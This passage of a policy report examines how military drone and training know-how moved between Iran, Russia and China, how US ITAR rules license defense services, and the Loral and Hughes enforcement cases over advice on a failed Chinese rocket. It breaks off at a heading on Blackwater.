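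Until 2026 all of this happened on the airframe that Iran had designed. The first jet models used it too. Russia wanted jets because a faster drone can outrun interceptors, and by January 2024 it was using an Iranian-made jet version, the Shahed-238, in Ukraine. About a year later, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was setting up production of its own version, the Geran-3, with a Chinese engine. But the old airframe was not strong enough for flight at such speeds, so Russia introduced two jet drones with new airframes in 2026. The Geran-4 has a reinforced body, and the Geran-5 looks more like a cruise missile. By August 2026 Russia had stopped making the Geran-3, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

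A Ukrainian intelligence source told Cotovio and colleagues that the average price Russia paid for a Shahed fell from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 in 2025. Even the lower price is above the $20,000 to $50,000 usually quoted. Buying a design is expensive at first, and the high price of the early drones covered much of the cost of learning.

### What went back to Iran

Iran received money, though perhaps not all it was owed. A Western intelligence official told Cotovio and colleagues that Iranian companies had complained that they were still owed money, partly because sanctions made payment difficult, and that Russia was withholding aircraft technology it had promised. CNN could not verify this. Lamson and Notte (2025) describe a growing imbalance, in which Iran needed Russian help more after Israel's attacks while Russia, with its own factories, needed Iran less.

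The war of 2026 changed what help Russia was willing to give Iran. In March a Western intelligence official told CNN that Russia was giving Iran specific advice on drone tactics from Ukraine, including how to choose targets, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Helping Iran With ‘Advanced Drone Tactics’* (2026). The Long War Journal's *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel* (2026) reported that Britain's defense secretary, John Healey, accused Moscow of "sharing tactics, training, and tech". AP reported a British intelligence assessment that Russia had almost certainly provided training before the war began. It also reported that a shipment of improved drones was on its way to Iran. One European official thought the shipment was small and largely symbolic. The Kremlin called reports of drone deliveries false.

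Khromaev, the Ukrainian officer who worked in the UAE, saw Iranian drones that lacked the navigation methods Russia had added. This suggests few of Russia's improvements had reached the drones Iran was firing that spring, although Iran could have used Russian advice on tactics without changing the aircraft. Iran asked Russia this year for advanced Gerans, including jet models, according to Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia’s jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. It is not clear whether Russia agreed.

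Sherman identifies Rubicon, a drone warfare center, as a Russian institution that might do the teaching. Russia's defense minister, Andrei Belousov, founded it in August 2024, and it trains instructors as well as pilots. An official who appears to be affiliated with Rubicon has taken part in negotiations with Iran, and a representative of the official's department visited Iran twice in 2024. Sherman rightly treats these contacts only as a reason to investigate.

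Know-how also spreads through universities, though more slowly. Iranians studying in Russia often work on projects with military uses, and some join bodies linked to Iran's armed forces when they return, according to RFE/RL's *From Russia With Expertise*. North Korea may be learning too. Ukrainian intelligence said in November 2025 that Russia planned to bring in 12,000 North Korean workers for the Alabuga plant, and Bermudez and colleagues think it more likely than not that North Korean drone designers have visited.

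### Russian courses for Chinese paratroopers

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has modern equipment but has not fought a major war for decades. Western governments accuse it of recruiting their former pilots, and it has also sought instruction from Russia. The main evidence of its dealings with Russia is about 800 pages of contracts and related papers that a hacker group called Black Moon obtained. *How Russia is Helping China Prepare to Seize Taiwan*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a 2023 agreement for Russia to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion. RUSI checked some details independently and thinks the papers are genuine, but warns that somebody may have altered or left out parts.

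The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* checked the same leak against Russian flight and customs records and used facial recognition to identify 40 Chinese officers and arms company employees who had visited. China first asked for the equipment in April 2022, six weeks after the invasion. In August 2023 the two sides agreed on what China would buy, and they probably signed the contract on October 15, 2024. A draft put its value at about $585 million. The evidence for the meetings and negotiations is stronger than the evidence for every clause of the contracts.

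The deal is mostly for armored vehicles that are dropped by parachute, but it also includes Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones. According to RUSI, drivers would first train at the factory that makes the vehicles, and the crews of command vehicles and anti-tank guns would train on simulators and other training equipment at a company in Penza. The whole battalion would then train in China, where Russian instructors would teach it to land, control its fire and maneuver as a unit. Russians would also teach Chinese aircrews to drop the vehicles. A repair center in China would receive the technical documents.

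A simulator can teach a driver or a gunner individually, but only by practicing together can a battalion learn what to do when its vehicles land in the wrong order or its commander loses contact with a company.

RUSI argues that the training and command procedures were probably worth more to China than the vehicles. China already had comparable vehicles, and dropping the whole Russian set at once would take about 35 Il-76 transport aircraft, but China had only 26. According to RUSI, China bought a full battalion's worth, with extra command vehicles, because the PLA wanted to practice at battalion scale under Russian instructors, who could teach only on Russian vehicles.

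RUSI's reading seems better than the alternative, that China might have wanted the vehicles to copy them. The agreements include technology for local production, but China had less reason to copy equipment it could already match. The value of the Russian experience is harder to judge. In 2022 Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airfield near Kyiv without armor and suffered for it, so part of what they can teach is how such an operation fails. Soong points out in *China–Russia military cooperation targeting Taiwan could link the European and Asia–Pacific theaters* that airborne skill would not be enough for an invasion anyway, because aircraft cannot carry enough troops to hold Taiwan.

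It is unclear whether the battalion has trained yet. The leaked files stop in May 2025, and The Kyiv Independent found that the parties were preparing a separate contract for the training. An earlier contract for Russia to automate the command of Chinese airborne troops was due by the end of 2022 but was still unfinished in 2025. The Russians were also careful not to give their customers information they hadn't paid for. When Chinese officers inspected an aircraft in Ryazan, they had to leave phones and cameras at the gate and hand over their notes to be checked.

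### Chinese courses for Russian soldiers

Reuters reported on May 19, 2026 that China had secretly trained about 200 Russian military personnel in late 2025. Its reporters had seen an agreement, written in Russian and Chinese, that officers of both countries signed in Beijing on July 2, 2025, and three European intelligence agencies supported the account. The two sides had agreed to allow no press coverage and tell no third party. In return, hundreds of Chinese troops would train in Russia, where smaller groups had trained since at least 2024.

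The Russians wrote internal reports on the courses afterwards, and Reuters saw several. *Russia approved secret China military training at top level, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) also reported the Beijing course in July.

| Place | Subject | What the Russians did |
|---|---|---|
| Shijiazhuang | Combined arms, for about 50 people | Fired mortars at targets that drones had found |
| Zhengzhou, according to officials | Air defense | Used jamming rifles, net throwers and drones against drones |
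| Yibin | Drone flying | Watched presentations, practiced on simulators, flew several FPV types and two other drones |
| Nanjing | Military engineering | Studied explosives, mines and bomb disposal |
| Beijing, three weeks | Radiological, chemical and biological protection | Learned to detect contamination and keep it out of ventilation systems |

Reuters' sources said the training was mostly about drones. But drones featured in just three of the five documented courses, and only the Yibin course was mainly about flying.

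Russia's soldiers had fought with drones for more than three years when they went to train with China's army, which had no such experience. Andrei Kartapolov, who heads the defense committee of Russia's parliament, called the report of this training nonsense and said that Russia had nothing to learn from China. The Russian officers' own reports are more informative. In one, on the Nanjing course, an officer praised the equipment, the simulators and the instructors' theoretical knowledge, but noted that the instructors lacked combat experience. Russians who knew the front could pick out what was useful to them, and they seem to have found a better way of teaching.

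Two of the intelligence agencies said a significant number of the Russians were ranking instructors, though Reuters gives no exact share. One agency said it had identified a handful of participants, from a junior sergeant to a lieutenant colonel, who later took part in drone operations in occupied Crimea and the Zaporizhzhia region. Their names were on a Russian list of those going to China, but Reuters could not independently confirm that they had fought. The agency thought it highly probable that many others had gone to Ukraine, which seems likely for serving soldiers but does not show that the Chinese courses made them better at their jobs.

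According to the July report, Belousov decided to send the delegation, and Colonel General Rustam Muradov, the deputy commander of Russia's land forces, led it.

### Chinese engineers at a Russian drone maker

Private Chinese experts had been working with Kupol, the maker of the Izhevsk drone, since 2024. Reuters reported in September 2025 that they had visited the company more than half a dozen times. According to a Kupol document, one group assembled drones from the Chinese company Sichuan AEE and trained Kupol's staff to use them, then went to a military test site. Other visitors worked on adapting a Chinese flight control computer and a new engine to the Garpiya, Kupol's version of the Shahed.

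The documents describe the visitors as employees of TSK Vektor, a Russian procurement company. European officials believed they came from two Chinese drone makers, AEE and Hunan Haotianyi. AEE used information from its own technicians to reply to feedback on the test flights. Experts had also accompanied Haotianyi's chief executive on several trips. Reuters could not confirm who employed the Haotianyi group or exactly what work the experts did. China's foreign ministry said that it was unaware of the collaboration and that China strictly controlled exports of drones and other goods with military uses.

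Kupol probably got something different from these visits than the soldiers got from their courses. An engineer who adapts an engine to a drone solves a problem for one factory, but the solution spreads when the factory builds thousands of those drones, even if nobody else learns how the engineer did it.

### How training the trainers multiplies a course

Soldiers pass their skills on to other soldiers, so it matters whether the 200 Russians included instructors. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of them were instructors and that each taught a class of ten after returning home. They would have passed the Chinese lessons on to 1,000 soldiers. If one student in ten became an instructor in each round, 200 instructors could teach 2,000 people in the second round, and 400 could teach 4,000 in the third. After three rounds, 7,000 soldiers would have learned something from the course in China without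 attending it.

In general, the number of instructors is multiplied each round by 1 + *fc*, where *c* is the class size and *f* is the share of students who become instructors. In the example this factor is two. If no students became instructors, the original 100 would still teach 1,000 people a round, but the total would grow by the same amount each round instead of doubling.

Real programs grow more slowly. Instructors get killed or transferred, and a school may run out of drones or simulators before it runs out of teachers. Some skill is also lost with each round of teaching, because later pupils never watched the original teacher, and mistakes spread to more people. Advice on Ukrainian jamming could be out of date by the third round. A good syllabus or a way of using simulators lasts longer, and these were what China could best supply.

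The calculation also overstates what China added, because only what was new to Russia counts as a transfer. Russia already had drone instructors, including those at Rubicon, who could teach more about combat than the Chinese could.

Russia's Alabuga drone factory planned for 810 workers on each of three daily shifts, or 2,430 people, and about 300 had trained in Iran. If all of them had stayed, about one worker in eight would have seen the Iranian production lines firsthand.

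### What outsiders could do

Export licensing could not have stopped these transfers, because the governments that would have had to refuse the licenses were arranging them. Outsiders had to rely on sanctions, public exposure and diplomacy, often after the training had started.

Washington publicized Russia's interest in Iranian drones in July 2022, before the first ones arrived, and later published what it knew about the instructors. This publicity made the denials less credible but did not stop the training. Kirby said on October 20 that the Iranian help would not change the course of the war. The same day, the EU and Britain imposed new sanctions on Iranians supporting Russia. The United States, Britain, France and Ukraine also took the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

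Sanctions on Iranian drone companies did not prevent Alabuga from finishing its order early. They probably raised the cost, since Iran insisted on dollars or gold, and the payment problems may have strained the relationship. Russia needed the training only once but needed parts for every drone, and the wider ban on selling electronics to Russia targeted those parts. But Russia found other suppliers, many of them Chinese.

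The leaked files describe one outside action that interrupted the teaching. When Israel struck a weapons factory in Isfahan in January 2023, the Iranians confined a visiting Alabuga group to its hotel in case Israel hit the sites the group was due to tour. The interruption cannot have lasted long, because Iran had trained about 300 people by the end of spring.

The EU sanctioned the two Chinese drone companies in April 2026, seven months after Reuters named them and about two years after the first visits to Kupol. By then Kupol's staff had already been trained. Sanctions may still discourage other companies from sending engineers, particularly those that sell in Europe, but it is too early to tell.

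On June 15, 2026, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that the bloc had verified reports that China's military had trained Russians to fight in Ukraine. Foreign ministers agreed that day to sanction several Chinese entities, according to *EU says China trained Russian troops* (Bermingham, 2026). Beijing had answered the original report by repeating that it was impartial. It called Kallas's comments "nothing but smears" and told Reuters in July that the allegations were "entirely unfounded". The secrecy clause suggests that China cared about being found out, so exposure may affect it more than it affected Iran. It is unclear whether more Russians have trained in China since.

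China has the most power to slow Russian drone production, because it supplies engines and electronics that Russia cannot easily replace. European governments would therefore gain more from persuading Beijing to cut off the parts than from sanctioning drone makers one by one. An official in Brussels told Reuters that the EU had to stop seeing China mainly in economic terms, but member states were still weighing any further response against their trade with it.

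## How the United States licenses military training and advice

A licensing office can control private trainers more easily than governments that exchange training with each other. An American company or veteran generally needs State Department permission to train a foreign army, even if the customer receives only advice.

### What counts as a defense service

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 gives the president power over exports of military goods and services. Presidents have delegated the licensing to the State Department, where the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the ITAR and keeps the US Munitions List, a register of weapons, military equipment and related services. Section 120.32 of the ITAR, which eCFR's *Defense service* reproduces, defines a defense service in three parts:

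- help to foreigners with a listed weapon or other defense article, at any stage from design and manufacture to use, repair and destruction
- supply of controlled technical data to foreigners
- military training of foreign units and forces, regular or irregular, which includes informal instruction, correspondence courses, publications, exercises and advice

U.S. licensing rules cover military training even if it involves no listed weapon, so an American who teaches a foreign army to scout with an ordinary camera drone needs the State Department's approval. The rule applies whether the class meets in Arizona or abroad.

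Help with a weapon is also a broad category. The department gave an example in August 2026 in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), a rule on civil aircraft that carry defenses against missiles. If such an aircraft is on the Munitions List, an American who repairs its brakes for a foreign owner is furnishing a defense service, even though the brakes are ordinary parts under the EAR. The department reasons that working brakes keep the whole aircraft available to its owner.

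An exporter who has lawfully sold a foreign army a drone may train that army in basic operation and maintenance without a separate agreement, according to CustomsMobile's *Exemptions for training and military service*. This exemption does not cover advanced maintenance, and a course in tactics would count as military training. Americans drafted into a foreign country's regular forces are also exempt. The text does not mention people who enlist by choice, such as the Western volunteers now flying FPV drones in Ukraine.

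### From application to license

Anyone in the business of furnishing defense services must register with the directorate. In January 2020 it published 14 questions and answers on how Americans working abroad get authorization, WorldECR (2020) reported.

The American side applies for State Department approval, usually of a technical assistance agreement. This is a contract with the foreign customer that cannot take effect until the department approves it in writing. (If the customer is also getting the right to manufacture something, the parties need a manufacturing license agreement instead.) The agreement must describe the help and any technical data, state how long it will last and name the countries involved. It must also contain standard clauses, including one that forbids the customer to pass the data or the service to anyone else without the department's consent and one that keeps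 the obligations to the US government in force after the contract ends.

Suppose a company wants to send six instructors to teach a foreign army to defend its bases against drones. Its application would set out the subjects, the units attending and any listed equipment the instructors will use. If the army later asked for a course on jamming, the company would need an amendment before it could agree.

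The directorate's licensing officers can send a case to the Pentagon, which judges the military risk, and to the State Department's regional and human rights offices. The State Department must notify Congress of the largest contracts. It can then approve the agreement, with or without conditions, refuse it, or return it without action, usually because something was missing. Exporters have suspected officials of returning applications to avoid missing a deadline. The department denied this in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) and added that the director of licensing reviews every application that staff recommend refusing.

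The United States nearly always denies licenses for certain countries under section 126.1 of the ITAR. In the version that FindLaw carried in January 2025, this policy of denial applied outright to Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. A second group, including Russia, Libya, Iraq and Sudan, had narrow exceptions. Libya's entry, for example, allowed training meant solely for security or disarmament assistance to its government. Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes* also lists Ethiopia, Hong Kong, Kyrgyzstan and Nicaragua.

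An American needs the department's approval even to pitch a service to one of these governments in enough detail for it to decide to buy. Anyone who knows of such a proposal or sale must report it immediately.

The list changes with foreign policy, sometimes quickly. In November 2025 the department changed Cambodia's entry, citing the country's "diligent pursuit of peace" in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. On October 1, 2026 it took Syria off the list of automatic refusals, after Washington rescinded the country's designation as a sponsor of terrorism, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The change took effect the same day, so a trainer whom the department would have refused automatically in September could have an application considered in October.

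### MPRI in Croatia

People still argue most about a license from 1994, when Serb rebels held about a quarter of Croatia and a UN arms embargo covered all of the former Yugoslavia. Croatia's defense minister, Gojko Šušak, asked Washington for help. That September, with the State Department's approval, Croatia signed contracts with Military Professional Resources Inc. (MPRI), a Virginia company that retired American officers had founded in the 1980s.

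The main program, the Democracy Transition Assistance Program, was officially meant to bring the Croatian army closer to NATO's standards. About fifteen instructors, mostly retired American soldiers, taught officers and sergeants classroom subjects such as leadership and management. A separate contract covered long-term planning advice to the defense ministry. MPRI supplied no weapons, and it said its staff taught no tactics and did not help plan operations.

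On August 4, 1995, Croatia launched Operation Storm and retook most of the rebel territory in about four days. Between 150,000 and 200,000 Serbs fled, and Croatian forces killed hundreds of Serb civilians who had stayed. Many observers thought the fast, well-coordinated attack looked American, and they knew that MPRI had been teaching in Zagreb. In 2010, Serbs from the region sued MPRI in a US court, alleging that it had trained the army for the offensive and helped plan it. The company denied this.

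The dates support MPRI's account. Its first courses began only in the spring of 1995 and had barely started when the Croatian army took Western Slavonia in a few days in early May. That army had been fighting and growing since 1991, many of its officers had served in the old Yugoslav army, and the rebels it faced in August got little help from Belgrade. A few dozen people in a classroom for one spring cannot have done much to change how its brigades fought. The possibility that retired generals influenced Croatian planners in conversation is harder to rule out, because a few people with access to a minister can matter a good deal and such talk leaves few records.

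The license could limit the subjects, the instructors, the students and the duration. But courses on leadership or logistics can also help an army conduct an offensive, and instructors can answer questions outside class on subjects that are not on the syllabus. The State Department could have stopped the program after the killings, which would have punished Croatia but not removed the knowledge its officers had already gained. There was also little outside scrutiny, since the law then required the department to notify Congress only of service contracts worth $50 million or more.

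### The July 2024 proposal

The department has been trying to rewrite the definition since at least 2011, with further proposals in 2013 and 2015, according to Stagg's *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (2025). It published its latest attempt, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), on July 29, 2024.

The proposal would change the current text's description of assistance from "including training" to "including training or consulting". The department presented this as a clarification. It already held that training goes beyond classroom teaching, and that an American provides a defense service by giving foreigners the tools to train themselves or by helping them develop such tools. A company that wrote a foreign army's drone syllabus or built its simulator exercises would therefore need approval even if its staff never met a student. The proposal also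 adds "disabling" and "degradation" to the listed actions against weapons, so that it plainly covers help with a cyberattack that only switches a weapon off.

The larger change would add two entries to the Munitions List, for intelligence assistance and military assistance. Both would apply whether or not a weapon was involved and would cover help to any foreign government, unit or force, or to its proxy or agent.

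| | Intelligence assistance | Military assistance |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Creating, supporting or improving intelligence activities, including by analysis or by taking part | Organizing forces; planning, leading or evaluating operations; improving capabilities through advice or training |
| Unpaid help | Exempt | Covered |
| Exemptions in both | Medical, legal, financial, translation and similar services; service as a draftee; general science, mathematics and engineering of the kind that schools teach | The same |
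| Further exemptions | Ordinary business IT; lawful work of US police and intelligence agencies; maintenance or repair | None |

Current law already covers a good part of the military entry, since its coverage of military training has never depended on a weapon being involved. The entry's clearest additions are in planning and organization. It would cover a consultant who redesigns a foreign army's drone units, or who reviews its last operation and explains what went wrong. It would not cover a volunteer who only fights, because the department wanted to catch "a higher level of support than front-line combatant activities", though other provisions might still apply.

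Payment for intelligence work would include lodging, gifts or political favors that the foreigner gave in exchange, as well as money. The department did not want to require licenses for hobbyists who share public satellite pictures of the war in Ukraine, so it used payment as a rough sign that the help was serious. That is a weak test, since a retired analyst with strong views may give better advice for free than a consultancy sells. The department seems to have had doubts too, because it invited alternatives, such as asking whether the foreigner had requested the help.

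### Commerce's twin and the objections

The Commerce Department published its own proposal the same day. In December 2022, Congress had expanded Commerce's power over Americans' work for foreign governments from military intelligence services to "military, security, and intelligence services." Commerce had already used its authority over U.S. persons that October to restrict Americans' work in Chinese chip plants.

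Under the new proposal, Americans would need a license to give "support" to foreign military end users, military production and more intelligence agencies, unless another US law already regulated the work. The military provisions would cover countries under US arms embargoes, along with Macau. Commerce would also restrict exports to "military-support end users", a new category for organizations that help an army but aren't part of it. Roughly, State would license Americans providing military skills in any country, and Commerce would regulate other useful work they did for rivals' armed forces.

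Companies and their lawyers mostly objected to the breadth of the proposed rules. The law firm ArentFox Schiff saw significant expansions in the State proposal, especially for help to foreign intelligence. It called this a murky area under the existing definition, and it would remain unclear because the proposal does not define "intelligence activities". For example, an American firm that sells reports on shipping traffic to a foreign interior ministry might be doing intelligence analysis or ordinary market research. Having two agencies with similar rules also makes it harder for companies to know which one to ask. Both agencies had invited comments, and State asked specifically about overlap.

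State forecast few new license applications because, it argued, people who do this kind of work usually already need a license for some related weapon. Stagg counts at least 27 comments on the rule, compared with more than 800 on a State proposal about space equipment later that year. Perhaps few people commented because the rule would affect few companies, but retired officers who consult on their own also have no trade association to write comments for them.

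Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. In its September 2025 agenda, the State Department promised a final rule on defense services within a year, but the old three-part definition was still in force on June 8, 2026, according to the eCFR. The department has amended the ITAR several times since. Crowell & Moring describe two rules of September 18, one on underwater vehicles and the other on country policies, and neither concerns training. On October 1 the department proposed a wider review of the Munitions List and some definitions, with comments open until November 30. Commerce does not appear to have finished its proposed rule either.

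### What a license cannot reach

Even the widest version of these rules would cover only some instructors. The ITAR binds U.S. persons everywhere and foreigners while they are in the United States, and it still applies to American weapons and technical data when they pass from one foreign owner to another. A Ukrainian instructor in the Gulf would therefore need American consent only to share controlled material, such as technical data about an American radar.

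Published information can be exported without a license, but Brown University's *Defense Services* warns faculty that even public-domain material, including the results of basic research, becomes part of a defense service if they use it to train a foreign military unit. A retired drone pilot can publish a book on tactics and let any army buy it, but needs a license to teach the same chapters to that army's officers. The law thus controls teaching, which seems to be the most important part of the transfer, since the laser laboratories had the published papers and still needed a visit.

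If a government turns hostile, Washington can stop sending spare parts, and the aircraft it sold will slowly become useless, but it cannot take back what students have learned. The clause against passing on a service still applies after the contract ends. To enforce it, officials would have to find out that a former student was teaching a third country's troops, and then persuade a foreign government to act. The best protection may be that some skills, such as coping with jamming, go out of date.

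Penalties give people a reason to apply for a license. Companies have paid large settlements for skipping it, and prosecutors have charged some individuals.

### The complaint from allies

American exporters and close allies have long complained that the ITAR slow down work with countries that Washington trusts. The State Department partly conceded this in its August 2026 rule, acknowledging that controls on aircraft maintenance could put US companies at an unnecessary disadvantage because foreign firms offer the same service without similar rules.

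Australia and Britain have the largest exception. In 2021 they formed the AUKUS security partnership with the United States, mainly to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Congress later ordered an exemption from ITAR licensing for the three countries. The State Department first had to certify that the two allies met the law's conditions, and in April 2024 it was still not ready to do so (Harris 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). An interim exemption took effect that September, and the department made it final on December 30, 2025.

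Approved companies and government bodies in the United States, Australia and Britain can now exchange most defense articles and services without a license, as long as these stay within the three countries' territory. More than 700 Australian and British entities have joined the scheme. An American firm can teach one of them drone tactics with only the paperwork the license exemption requires, unless the subject is on a list of excluded technologies. Over three months, the State Department found that about 18 percent of license requests for Australia and Britain fell under that list. It decided those cases in 16.6 days on average, within the legal limits of 30 and 45 days.

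The 18 percent is a share of applications, so it is a poor measure of how important the remaining exclusions are. Commenters complained about an entry that covers technical data and services for submarines, which are central to the partnership, but the State Department kept it. They also asked about a case in which Australia's defense department hires an American company to advise on a classified surveillance system. Australia supplies all the secret information, and the company provides only its judgment, exporting no hardware, software or technical data. The State Department replied that the company still needs a license if the service is itself classified, because one purpose of the rules is to keep American "expertise and know-how" in line with American policy.

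The exemption also has a geographic limit. Several commenters wanted it to cover the three countries' forces when they deploy. The department added a separate exemption that lets contractors supporting those forces move American equipment with them, under conditions that DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) sets out. This second exemption does not cover services, so an American could train a British air defense regiment in England under the first one but need a license to keep advising it after it deployed to the Gulf. One commenter recommended adding Canada, but the department declined because the law that created the original exemption did not include it. Canada keeps its own older exemption.

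### Rules outside the United States

Most arms exporters control weapons more tightly than the people who teach others to use them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has coordinated export controls since 1996, does include technical assistance, such as instruction, training or consulting, in its definition of technology. In 2006 its members also agreed on best practices for intangible transfers. But the rules cover only knowledge related to goods on the group's lists, so they apply to teaching someone how to design a military drone's guidance system but probably not to a course for staff officers on coordinating drones with artillery. The commitments are also not legally binding, and each member writes and enforces its own law. Iran and China are not members, and Russia's membership did not prevent its exchanges with Iran.

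The European Union has binding rules, but they are narrow. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods requires a license for technical assistance if the authorities have told the provider that the goods involved may be used in a program for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. A provider who already knows this must report it. Sanctions go further for particular countries. For example, the EU has banned technical assistance to Russia related to military goods since 2014. A former European officer who teaches tactics in a country that is not under an embargo may need no permission under EU law, although some member states have stricter rules.

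Enforcement is the common weakness. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-proliferation Efforts* (2018), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, found that states interpret the controls differently, for instance on when storing data with a foreign cloud provider counts as an export, and that authorities have trouble detecting transfers that never pass through customs. Governments rely heavily on companies and universities to police themselves, but an individual such as a retired pilot lacks the compliance department that a large manufacturer has.

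The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers conventional weapons, their ammunition and their parts, but not training or other services. Before exporting an armed drone, a member has to consider whether the buyer might use it to commit war crimes, but the treaty does not require this before the member lets a company train the drone's crew. The United States signed the treaty in 2013, renounced it in 2019 and is not a party.

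## Rocket advice, Blackwater and Project Raven: three US enforcement cases

When American officials catch someone supplying defense services without a license, they usually settle and publish the charges, which include dates, subjects and sometimes the name of the person who reported the problem. Three of the best-documented cases involve satellite makers who advised China on a failed rocket, a security company that trained foreign police and soldiers, and former intelligence staff who ran hacking operations for the UAE.

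### The review of a Chinese rocket failure

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over before it cleared the launch tower and hit a hillside 22 seconds after liftoff. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. This was the third Long March failure in 38 months with an American-built satellite on board. Insurers had paid out almost $500 million on such failures, and they refused to cover the next launch until outside experts reviewed China's explanation.

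China Great Wall, the state company that sold the launches, asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Daimler-Benz and Loral's American competitor Hughes, along with three retired specialists. They met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto in late April and in Beijing a week later. The fullest account is *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, a chapter of the U.S. House Select Committee's 1999 Cox Report.

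Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the inertial measurement unit, which tracks the rocket's orientation. The reviewers objected that this did not explain the data the rocket had transmitted in flight. They named two other places where the fault might be and recommended testing all three. The investigators ran the tests, dropped their explanation and reported in October 1996 that an amplifier had failed in one of the two places the reviewers had named.

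The reviewers' report ran to about 200 pages. It also advised the Chinese to test parts under more realistic flight loads, train staff in careful handling, and add backups for parts whose failure would destroy the rocket. This advice was ordinary good engineering, but a US interagency team that studied the case in 1998 worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Westerners diagnose a failure, because China could use that skill on all its rockets and missiles.

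It is harder to say how much China gained. Loral said the reviewers had only agreed with a Chinese finding about a defective solder joint. In a rebuttal republished by the Federation of American Scientists (1999), China said its scientists had found the fault independently and that bad welding had nothing to do with rocket design. The timing weakens both accounts, because China changed its explanation only after it had the reviewers' report. But the 1998 team said only that the report may have helped China find the cause sooner, and it thought China was unlikely to use that guidance system in future long-range missiles.

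According to Kan's *China* (2003), a chronology for the US Congress, China reported 27 consecutive successful launches from October 1996 to the end of 2002. An organization that had just lost several rockets would have tightened its quality control even without American advice, so the streak is weak evidence that the advice helped.

Hughes had given similar help a year earlier, after another Long March destroyed its Apstar-2 satellite in January 1995. The Pentagon concluded in 1998 that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in their models of the loads on a rocket in flight and given them enough know-how to fix them. Hughes denied advancing China's missiles and pointed out that the Commerce Department had approved its report. A single Commerce licensing officer had approved it without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department.

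### How Washington found out

Loral nearly caught the 1996 violation itself. In April, Lim called Loral's president, Robert Berry, from China and got permission to chair the review. Berry mentioned it the next day at a meeting of the company's security committee, where an outside member, Stephen Bryen, said that any report should go to the State Department before it went to the Chinese. Everyone agreed, but nobody was assigned to tell Lim, and Loral's export control manager later explained that "we were waiting for somebody to tell us."

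A Loral engineer faxed the draft report to China Great Wall on May 7 and the final version on May 10. A few days later Robert Kovac, an export analyst at the Pentagon, read in the trade newspaper Space News that the report had gone to China. He called Loral's Washington representative and asked whether the company had a license. Loral's export control officer met officials the following day. The State Department then ordered Loral and Hughes to stop and asked them for full disclosures, which the Cox committee described as "voluntary", in quotation marks. The order prevented a third meeting planned for June.

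The Justice Department began a criminal investigation in September 1997. The case became a political scandal in 1998, when the New York Times reported it. President Clinton had just approved the launch of another Loral satellite in China, and Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that the chairman had corruptly influenced the decision.

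Prosecutors never brought charges. In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement without admitting or denying the government's claims. The company would pay a $14 million fine over seven years without interest, according to The Washington Times (2002), and spend at least $6 million on compliance.

Hughes took longer to settle than Loral. In December 2002 the State Department filed 123 charges against Hughes and Boeing, which had bought the Hughes satellite business in 2000. The department complained that, unlike Loral, they had failed to recognize how serious the violations were. It also accused Hughes of applying to use a Chinese interpreter without mentioning that the interpreter's father was a Chinese general. In March 2003 the companies settled for $32 million and agreed to appoint outside compliance officers, according to Via Satellite's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003).

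### What the satellite controls cost

Congress tightened satellite export controls before the settlements. The Clinton administration had moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to Commerce in 1996, and a 1998 law moved it back, effective March 15, 1999. The change put satellites and their parts under munitions export controls, even for sales to allies.

The law fitted the Hughes review of 1995, which a Commerce official had approved alone, better than it fitted Loral's case. Loral already had State Department licenses for Intelsat 708 but had not applied for another to cover the failure review. With that license, a US government monitor would almost certainly have attended the review, but that might not have been enough. Al Coates, an Air Force officer who monitored launches in China, said Hughes employees often discussed sensitive information carelessly even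 when monitors were present.

American manufacturers lost much of their market in the following years. Before 1999 they held an average of 83 percent of the commercial satellite market, according to The Space Review. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated* reports a fall from 73 percent to 27 percent. The starting figures presumably differ because they cover different years or were counted differently. SpaceNews reported that the association estimated manufacturers' lost satellite revenue at $21 billion, and that more than 70 percent of the companies that answered its survey said they had lost sales because of the controls.

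These figures come mostly from an industry lobby that wanted looser rules, and companies have a reason to blame lost orders on the government. Only a handful of firms build large communications satellites, which cost $200 million to $500 million each, so a few orders can move market shares a lot. The telecommunications bust of the early 2000s also cut demand. Via Satellite (2008) described the losses as dramatic but noted that the controls were not their only cause.

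But the controls clearly caused some of the fall. The French company Alcatel began selling satellites without controlled American parts, and its customers could launch these on Chinese rockets. The rule had given foreign competitors a selling point unrelated to quality. Neither the market shares nor the survey shows what would have happened without the law, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the fall it explains.

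In 2013 Congress let the president loosen the controls again, and in 2014 most commercial satellites and their parts returned to Commerce Department control. The ban on exporting them to China stayed, as did State Department control over helping foreigners analyze a launch failure, whoever built the satellite. The government had restricted hardware for fifteen years in response to a case about advice, and the controls it kept in 2014 were much closer to the original problem.

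### Blackwater's unlicensed training

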